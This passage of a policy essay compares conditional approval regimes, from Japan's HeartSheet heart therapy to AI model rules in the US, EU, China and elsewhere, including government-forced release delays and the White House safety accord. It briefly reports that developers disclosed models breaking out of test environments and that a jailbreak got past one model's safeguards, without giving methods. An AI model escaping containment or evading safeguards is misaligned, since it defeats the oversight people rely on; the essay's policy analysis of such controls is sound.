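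The first product to use the route was HeartSheet, Terumo's treatment for severe heart failure. Technicians grew cells from the patient's own muscle into thin sheets, which surgeons placed on the heart. The ministry approved it in September 2015 based on a trial with seven patients and no control group, and supporting data from 19 patients with related conditions. The researchers decided only afterwards to judge the trial by how much blood the heart pumped with each beat. By that measure, five patients had not changed and two were worse, according to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*.

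If the treatment improved one patient in three, there was only about a 6% chance that none of seven would improve, so the trial was mild evidence against the product. Supporters could argue that these patients were expected to get worse, so staying the same might be a success, but the trial had no control group to test this.

The ministry gave Terumo five years to provide data on 60 treated patients and 120 similar patients who had not had the treatment. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* (Matsui, Israsena and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company had recruited fewer than ten patients halfway through. In 2018 the ministry extended the deadline by three years. Terumo eventually submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 controls, which did not show that the treatment delayed death from heart disease or improved the heart's pumping. On 19 July 2024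 a ministry committee concluded that HeartSheet did not qualify for ordinary approval, and Terumo stopped selling it the next day.

HeartSheet had been on sale for almost nine years. It cost about 14.8 million yen (roughly $99,000) per patient, or nearly $5 million for the 49 patients treated. National health insurance covered it, although patients usually paid part of the bill. Matsui and colleagues cite critics who say that insurance coverage weakens the incentive to finish the research, because the company already has income from the treatment and patients have no reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

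Withdrawal was easy because only a few dozen patients had used the product and no hospital depended on it. Having so few patients had also made it hard to find out whether the product worked. A popular product would probably have produced an answer sooner, but more people would also have defended it when its approval expired.

People disagree about whether the HeartSheet case shows that the system worked. Hakariya and colleagues think that the committee judged the final data fairly and that the route worked as intended at that stage, but they doubt that HeartSheet should have been approved at all, and they recommend that companies begin the confirming trial before approval. Verma and Arora (2026), in *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, see the withdrawal as proof of genuine accountability and call it the only case in which later evidence ended a conditional approval of this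 kind in Japan. But Hakariya and colleagues also list Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries, which its maker withdrew after a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit. By their count, the ministry had conditionally approved four regenerative products by November 2024, of which two had been withdrawn and none had gained ordinary approval.

Both withdrawals support having an expiry date, but they do not show that the original decisions were sound. The law sets no minimum effect size or statistical test for a presumed benefit. The ministry published its first dedicated guidance on the route in March 2024. Verma and Arora note that its suggested sample sizes are only for planning and are not a threshold for approval.

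The ministry has continued to use the route. In May 2025 it conditionally approved Elevidys, an American gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. In March 2026 it did the same for the first two treatments made from iPS cells, which scientists produce by returning ordinary adult cells to an early, flexible state. Sumitomo Pharma's Amchepry is for Parkinson's disease, and ReHeart, from the start-up Cuorips, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. Their main trials had seven and eight patients, about as few as HeartSheet's, and no control groups. Whether these approvals turn out better may depend on how quickly the companies complete their follow-up studies.

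### Did other countries loosen their rules in response?

Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) argue in *Science* that Japan's law was one step in an international loosening of regulation. South Korea's regulator approved three stem cell products in 2011 and 2012, the first in the world. Scientists elsewhere were sceptical of the evidence, and Korea's national health insurance paid for only one of the four products approved by 2014. But in November 2012, an industry group in Japan told a cabinet committee that Korea had approved five times as many cell products as Japan in two years. Japan passed its law the following year.

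| Country | What people there cited | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Korea's approvals | New conditional route, passed in 2013 |
| **India** | Japan's route | Conditional approval of a stem cell product in 2015 |
| **Britain** | Japan's law | Warning from a government expert group in 2014 about lost competitiveness |
| **United States** | Japanese and European rules | Failed bill in 2016 to allow sale after mid-stage trials, then a new fast-track designation |

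This is better evidence of a race to the bottom than a coincidence of dates, because officials and lobbyists named the foreign rule they were responding to. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner trace this kind of argument back to 1973, when a researcher found that Britain approved drugs faster than the United States. Free-market groups then used this "drug lag" to argue for weaker American rules. Advocates can cite any country with faster approvals, whatever the quality of its evidence.

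But the influence seems to have weakened as it spread. Japan changed its law, while the British group only warned of a disadvantage. In the United States, the designation Congress created speeds up a company's dealings with the FDA but does not itself permit the sale of a product. India approved one product on the Japanese model, but its 2019 drug rules require stem cell products to follow the same procedures as ordinary drugs, according to Matsui and colleagues.

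Japan also had its own reasons. The government had invested heavily in regenerative medicine and made deregulation part of its economic strategy. The idea of selling a treatment before the final stage of trials came partly from an American think tank, the Heartland Institute, whose proposal a Japanese activist translated and took to officials. Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner do not claim that it was the sole cause. Korea's approvals may mostly have given Japanese reformers an argument for something they already wanted.

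It is also hard to show that patients were worse off. In a university announcement by Stephanie Allen, *Relaxing of regulations for regenerative medicines has cascading effect internationally* (2019), Sleeboom-Faulkner said one would assume standards were slipping but conceded that this is difficult to prove, partly because many of the patients are terminally ill. Strict laws do not guarantee protection. Matsui and colleagues cite counts showing that the number of American clinics offering unapproved stem cell treatments rose from 570 in 2016 to 2,754 in 2021, despite the FDA's attempts to close them. Japan's system also requires committees to review treatments that clinics offer without a marketing approval. Its defenders say that an imperfect check on every treatment is better than a strict rule that many clinics ignore.

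The loosening has not clearly spread to international guidance. The World Health Organization and the International Society for Stem Cell Research still call for rigorous evidence before general use, according to Matsui and colleagues, but neither can oblige a government to comply. The medicines regulators' council, ICH, has agreed technical guidelines on, for example, how to compare batches after a change in manufacturing and how to track where a gene therapy travels in the body. Verma and Arora find that regulators still differ over how much evidence of benefit to require when only a few patients are available to test. Japan chose to be lenient on that question, and there is no binding international rule on it that the Japanese approvals could have weakened.

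## What governments approve, test or register in AI, and which common standards are being written

Outside the EU, no binding international rule sets out what an AI developer must prove before releasing a model, so almost all national AI rules have come before an international one. In most countries a developer can release a new model without approval, whenever it likes, and the law at most requires it to test the model, publish documents or notify someone. China is the main exception. The United States has formally ruled out an approval system, but in the summer of 2026 its government twice decided when the public could use a new model.

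| | What the developer must do before release | Must an authority agree? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, federal** | Nothing by law, but the government asks for early access to some models | Not formally, though in practice it has had to |
| **California and New York** | Assess the risks of the largest models and publish a safety framework | No |
| **EU, general-purpose models** | Document the model and, for the largest, assess and reduce risks | No, but the Commission can restrict a model later |
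| **EU, high-risk uses** | Show that the system meets the AI Act, from December 2027 | Only for some products |
| **China** | Pass a security assessment and file the service | Yes, in practice |
| **South Korea** | Label AI output and manage the risks of the largest models | No |
| **Japan and Britain** | Nothing specific to AI | No |

### Two American releases that needed permission

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, so that they could repair their systems. The White House, which had opposed new AI rules, then began to consider reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares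 American and foreign AI rules.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but withdrew it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, as the legal site Lawfare noted.

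The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive the model, and may help the government choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

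Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model already in public use. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic is not a neutral source, and outsiders cannot check its account because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, the government has not published the directive.

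On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). It released them broadly on 9 July, after the administration consented. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

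Two think tanks with different politics called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in all but name. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The order itself, however, contains no penalty for refusing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect companies that stay out to be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. That puts pressure on companies to take part but does not ban them from staying out. The export directive was a ban, but it rested on a different power and applied to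 one company.

For the two models, the government's decisions worked like approvals, but they gave the public and other governments less information than approvals of cars and medicines do. The Dutch vehicle authority kept its test data on Tesla confidential, but it had to send a file to other governments, and it applied a criterion set out in a public law. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By mid-October it had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether participating developers could share models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

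Foreign regulators therefore have nothing to rely on or copy, except that the model is on sale. They may also have less evidence of their own. Chatham House points out that restricting foreign access shuts out allied countries' testing institutes as well as adversaries. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days.

### The White House Accord

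On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had broken out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

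The accord covers more kinds of harm than the June order, whose classified test covers only hacking, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and the text states only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

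It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

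The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against, and each company will write its own standards. None of the dated commitments covers who is qualified to audit or who supervises the auditors. Europe's old system for medical devices had a similar weakness, but national authorities supervised the certifiers, and a device could not go on sale without a certificate.

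### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by making their requirements law. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe and to publish a framework describing how they do so. Developers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Neither state reviews models before release.

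Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations whose developers had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often do not disclose how much computing power they have used.

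CSIS describes the states as laboratories, as Brandeis did, and reports which requirements survived. California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Drafts of both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after industry opposition. California now requires companies only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation in a bill it approved in 2026. The lighter laws also resemble what large developers were already doing, so high compliance would prove little about the laws' effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same doubt about high compliance with treaties.

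Some developers were already doing little. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism.

The administration wants a single national law to replace the state ones. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but a bipartisan draft in June 2026 would override some of them temporarily, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress passes such a law, states could not set stricter rules than the national ones, and so could not push the national limits upwards as California did with car exhaust.

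### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets common rules for 27 countries, so it is both a regional law and the nearest thing to a binding international standard. It has separate rules for models and for their uses.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and the Commission can extend these duties to smaller models it considers equally dangerous. The Commission does not approve models before release, but since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, impose fines and, as a last resort, order a developer to restrict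 or withdraw a model.

The Act describes these duties only broadly. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets them out in detail for companies that choose to sign it. Under the code, a company has to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by about the time it releases the model. It also has to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified people. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group that wrote that part of the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused in 2025, but signed the White House Accord a year later.

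The EU requires proof of compliance before sale for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. In most cases the developer checks its own system, declares that it complies and enters it in a public database. Only a minority of systems need an outside certificate, mainly AI built into products such as medical devices that already needed one. The EU system therefore mixes the American and European methods for approving cars.

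These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. It also gave somewhat larger companies some concessions that the Act had reserved for small ones, such as simpler paperwork. The Act mostly exempts systems that were on sale before the starting date unless their makers significantly change the design, so the delay will increase the number of exempt systems. The EU had the same problem with medical devices certified under its 1993 rules, although those certificates have an end date.

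Each member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox for testing AI systems, though the EU has postponed that deadline too. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined during the test, but it still has to pay for any harm it causes. Afterwards it receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Spain started a pilot before the Act's rules applied, admitted 12 systems, and published practical guides based on the results. Other countries can use these guides, which explain how to meet the Act's requirements but do not change them.

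### China

China's system is much closer to approval. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and exempt research and companies' internal use. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, has to complete a security assessment and a filing before launch. Provincial officials examine the application and pass it to the national cyberspace regulator, which publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. The process is formally a filing, but the company may not open the service until the regulator has accepted its documents.

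The criteria, unlike the American ones, are public. A technical document from February 2024, later the basis of a national standard, sets numerical thresholds. The developer must sample at least 4,000 items of its training data, and at least 98% must be acceptable. The developer must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The list of unacceptable content begins with threats to the political order and also includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy.

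This test is good at finding common faults. A model that gives unacceptable answers 12% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing the 1,000-question test. But a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions would give none during the test 90% of the time, and it would pass even if it gave one. The assessment was designed mainly to control content, and until recently it had little to do with the abilities that worried the Americans, such as hacking.

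By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services. Companies that build an application on a model that has completed its filing go through a simpler registration with their province, which is a form of reliance within one country.

### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, to take extra care with "high-impact" uses that could seriously affect someone's life or rights, and to manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The government is not fining anyone for at least the first year. A company unsure whether its system counts as high-impact can ask the ministry, but it does not need permission to launch. Japan's 2025 act contains no fines and relies on guidance and companies' cooperation.

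Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with the developers, as it did with Fable 5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Levi and colleagues consider the British government's role more institutionalised than the American one, although both are voluntary.

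### Which common standards exist and which are late

The joint committee of ISO and the IEC has published the most AI standards. It released a terminology standard in 2022, guidance on risk management in early 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI, at the end of 2023. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that the company has set objectives, assigned responsibilities and reviews its work, but gives little information about whether a particular model is safe.

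The European standards matter more legally. A system that follows the finished standards is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the AI Act, so the standards will determine in detail what "accurate" or "robust" requires. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work and released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment. The delay is due partly to the long, consensus-based procedure that Büthe and Mattli describe and partly to the novelty of the subject. There was no agreed way, for example, to measure whether a hiring system treats people fairly.

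Government testing institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. They have run joint tests of models, including one of how AI agents behave in several languages, to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model. This is useful groundwork for mutual recognition, because regulators cannot sensibly accept each other's tests until they know that they are measuring the same thing. The network has not written any safety requirements. In late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name in favour of measurement, evaluation and science. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from theirs.

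The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It is a discussion forum with a scientific panel attached and cannot impose rules. Chatham House argued just beforehand that useful minimum rules could not work without the United States, whose government prefers bilateral deals. The American government's 2025 plan aims to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies the country does take part in, and to promote approaches there that favour innovation and "reflect American values", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

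### When national text became common text

The clearest documented transfer from national regulators to an international body concerns AI in medical devices. In October 2021 the American, Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for developing devices that use machine learning, in which software learns from data. Under the principles, developers should, for example, keep test data separate from training data and monitor how a model performs once doctors are using it. The regulators wrote that they hoped international bodies would build on the principles. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which all three belong, published its own ten principles.

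The IMDRF list clearly derives from the 2021 one, with the same ten subjects in the same order. Most of the changes make it slightly more demanding. Under the first principle, developers should now also understand the device's intended use, and the second adds good practice in medical device design to good software engineering. The seventh, on testing how well doctors and software work together, now refers to the place where doctors will use the device. The fifth principle became looser. It covers the reference against which testers judge the software, such as a diagnosis agreed by several radiologists. In 2021 the reference was to rest on the best available methods, whereas in 2025 it only has to be fit for purpose. That may be more realistic, since the best method can be an operation that nobody would perform just to check an image.

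On the whole the requirement stayed about as strong and reached more countries, but it had never been very strong. Neither text contains a number or a test that a device could fail, and a regulator that already asked for good evidence would not have had to change anything. The later text also carried over principles rather than an approval. The FDA had already authorised several hundred devices that use AI, and reviewing them presumably taught its staff what goes wrong, but nothing in the principles can be traced to a particular device.

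In the second case, the computing threshold, the common rule became stricter than the national one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS finds that this figure became a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, who were drafting their chapter on such models at around the same time. They chose 10²⁵. On the May 2026 count, the EU's strictest duties covered about 18 models, six times as many as the American figure would have. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same figure in their laws, which are looser than the order because they add the revenue condition.

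A third transfer went from an international text to US state law. In Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage severe risks. California and New York have since made this compulsory. CSIS doubts that anyone was simply copying, and thinks the rules developed together because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part everywhere. Bengio, for instance, supported California's failed bill before he worked on the European code. This overlap makes it hard to credit or blame any one government for the rules.

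The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 had little influence on the later European standard for AI quality management. It was finished and certifiable when the Europeans began drafting, so adopting it would have saved time. But it lets each organisation decide which risks matter to it. The EU had already fixed the purpose of its standard in law, through the AI Act, which is about risks to the health, safety and rights of other people. The Europeans therefore started their own standard, which caused some of the delay that led the EU to postpone the Act.

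### The argument over a national law

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an American law requiring companies that develop the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

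Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that firms had shaped a regulation to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because complying with rules has fixed costs. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million. The ICLE, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, raises the same worry about the June order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), even though the order is voluntary.

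A size threshold answers much of this concern. With California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would be at most 4% of a covered company's revenue, and smaller companies would pay nothing. A leading company trying to protect its position would also have little reason to ask for the waiting period, which would hold back whoever was ahead. So far, industry has visibly succeeded only in making rules lighter, as with those on outside evaluators in California and New York. Regulatory capture is still possible in Amodei's case, because a law written around the practices of a few laboratories could burden a newcomer that works differently, and the thresholds can change.

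The stronger objection is that an American wait of 60 to 90 days would not bind Chinese developers and, if they are only months behind, could use up a good part of the American lead. The June order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" for this kind of reason, and Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) records Trump's fear that the May draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. OpenAI adds that restrictions keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Abiri would answer that such leads do not last. Supporters of a law can also point out that companies faced restrictions in 2026 even without one. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview began. Those delays were short, but companies could not have predicted them and had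 no published standard on which to base an appeal.

That is why some supporters of strict rules and some supporters of lighter ones both want a statute. Anthropic's June statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the June order rejects an FDA for AI but has the government build a test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which is the first thing such an agency would need.

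## How far the lessons from cars, medicines and banks carry over to AI

An agency that approved AI would find some products fairly easy to judge. For example, software that sorts photographs of moles is a medical device, and device regulators know how to identify and count missed cancers. A frontier model would be harder to judge because it can draft contracts, find security holes and answer questions about chemistry, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do. The earlier cases are therefore a much better guide to approving products like the mole software than to approving frontier models.

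### AI inside cars, clinics and banks

When AI is part of a regulated product, the law of that sector determines whether an early approval shapes the later rule. The European Commission must propose new vehicle rules after it authorises an exemption, whatever software steers the car. Medical device law imposes no such duty. For credit scoring, the EU wrote the common requirements first, but it exempted systems already on sale. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, so early products can stay in use despite a strict rule.

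Copying another country's decision is riskier for AI than for most devices, because AI software learns from data about particular people. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, has recommended conditional use of DERM, Skin Analytics' system for checking photographs of skin lesions for cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) found that most of the evidence came from people with white skin. A regulator in a country where most patients have darker skin would learn little from that decision, even though the software is identical. A model that predicts defaults among American borrowers may fail abroad for the same reason.

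The evidence view fits these products well. Hospitals record biopsies, banks record defaults and police record serious crashes, whether or not AI was involved. Software can also log every case it handles, which hospitals did not do with stents.

A hospital can switch the software off in a day, but the people who used to do the work may have left. According to a 2021 report cited by NICE, the English NHS had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies. If hospitals fill that gap with software and then lose it, patients could wait longer than before. An approval is easier to reverse if it requires keeping enough staff to manage without the product.

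### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Product rules bind the company that makes the medical or credit software. If that company builds on another developer's general model, the rules may not reach that developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that such rules, when weak, can reduce safety.

In the simplest version, a developer raises a model's safety from zero, and a specialist then raises it further for a particular use. Customers pay an amount equal to the final safety level, and the two firms split the revenue. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, each firm earns half a unit for every unit of safety, so each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost more than it earns. The product's final safety level is 0.50.

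Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, which is less than the firms were already achieving. Even this requirement can do harm, because the developer now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.49, at a cost of 0.240. The specialist still makes a small profit on its revenue of 0.245, and the developer collects 0.245 for no effort.

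| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.38** | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

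If the firms share revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and floors near the bottom of that range reduce it most. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones raise safety. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms renegotiate their shares. Under the 0.49 floor, the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but safety is still 0.49. They prove that some floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some.

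Minimum requirements on both the developer and the specialist can leave both firms better off. An informal agreement would not achieve this, because the specialist acts after the developer. Once the developer has added 0.50, the specialist would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it kept its promise. This is one innocent reason a company might ask for regulation, and it supports the EU's choice to put duties on model developers as well as on the makers of high-risk products.

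The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that both firms know each other's costs, and that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce the floor perfectly. Nobody can yet measure and enforce safety that way for a frontier AI model. The model also has only one regulator. Firms cannot move abroad, no other government can copy or undercut the rule, and no committee later writes a common one. A low floor does harm here even without the competition between countries that drives a race to the bottom. We can therefore infer little from the result about whether one country's early approval weakens another's rules. The result does suggest a problem for a country whose regulator can bind local software makers but not the American company whose AI model they use, although the economic model does not cover that case.

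### Frontier models do not stay where a government approves them

No law makes the first release of a frontier model a later standard for any country. Other governments hardly need to copy the first government's decision for the model to reach their users. Tesla needed each country's acceptance before drivers there could use its system, but a company can offer an online model in most of the world on the day its own government allows it. This supports the lock-in view, because countries that would have resisted may already have users who would miss the product.

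A company running a model on its own computers can still refuse customers. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). But such control works better for a short list of companies than for the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the June shutdown covered everyone because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

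Models with released weights are a different case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Users can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy, and even harmless customisation can accidentally weaken the safeguards. If the developer fixes a flaw, only users who choose to install the fix get it.

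Published weights are the strongest case for lock-in among the products considered so far. Holding out against a lax approval works only if the first country can withdraw it, and nobody can withdraw published weights. A later standard could cover only later models. It could still be strict, because the old models persist but the old rule does not. The largest models also need so much computing power that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them.

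Open weights also strongly support the evidence view, because researchers in any country can examine the model directly, check the developer's claims and rehearse attacks with the same tools an attacker would have. Open-weight releases are the hardest to undo, but they also give other regulators the most to study. Tse and colleagues propose stricter limits before release, arguing that monitoring and access controls cannot make up for mistakes afterwards. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that publishes weights, so it has some interest in showing that the risks are manageable.

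### Approved versions, secret findings and rare disasters

Regulators usually approve a fixed design, but AI products can change soon after release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of its release. In more than 99% of cases, the new filter blocked the bypass that had alarmed the government, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. Such easy changes make lock-in less of a concern, as they did when Tesla cut its speed margin. They also make evidence go out of date, because a test of the June version does not fully apply to the one on sale in July. An authority could require approval of every substantial change if it had enough staff.

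Secrecy does more harm to the evidence view. A full account of how someone got past a model's safeguards would also help the next attacker, so some findings have to stay confidential. But that doesn't justify withholding them from other governments' testers. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute might lose access to new models from both companies. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the *Telegraph*, the Trump administration had asked the companies not to share models with the institute before release, but had dropped the request by 11 October.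 No treaty or statute protects countries that rely on such access from another reversal.

Even full access to the data might not reveal the worst harms. ActuIA reports that the first 50 partners in the April preview of Mythos, a limited trial, found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in their own software. The trial quickly produced valuable evidence of what the model could do, but poor evidence about misuse, because Anthropic had picked partners who were trying to defend their systems. If one person in 10 million would use such a model to attack a hospital network, a trial with 100,000 ordinary users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person.

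Grey and Segerie (2025) add in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that societies cannot learn from a failure they do not survive, so the worst risks need to be prevented. Supporters of early use can answer that testers can act as attackers without a large trial or any real victims. Such tests find only the attacks that someone thinks of, but they reveal more about rare misuse than a clean record of ordinary use does.

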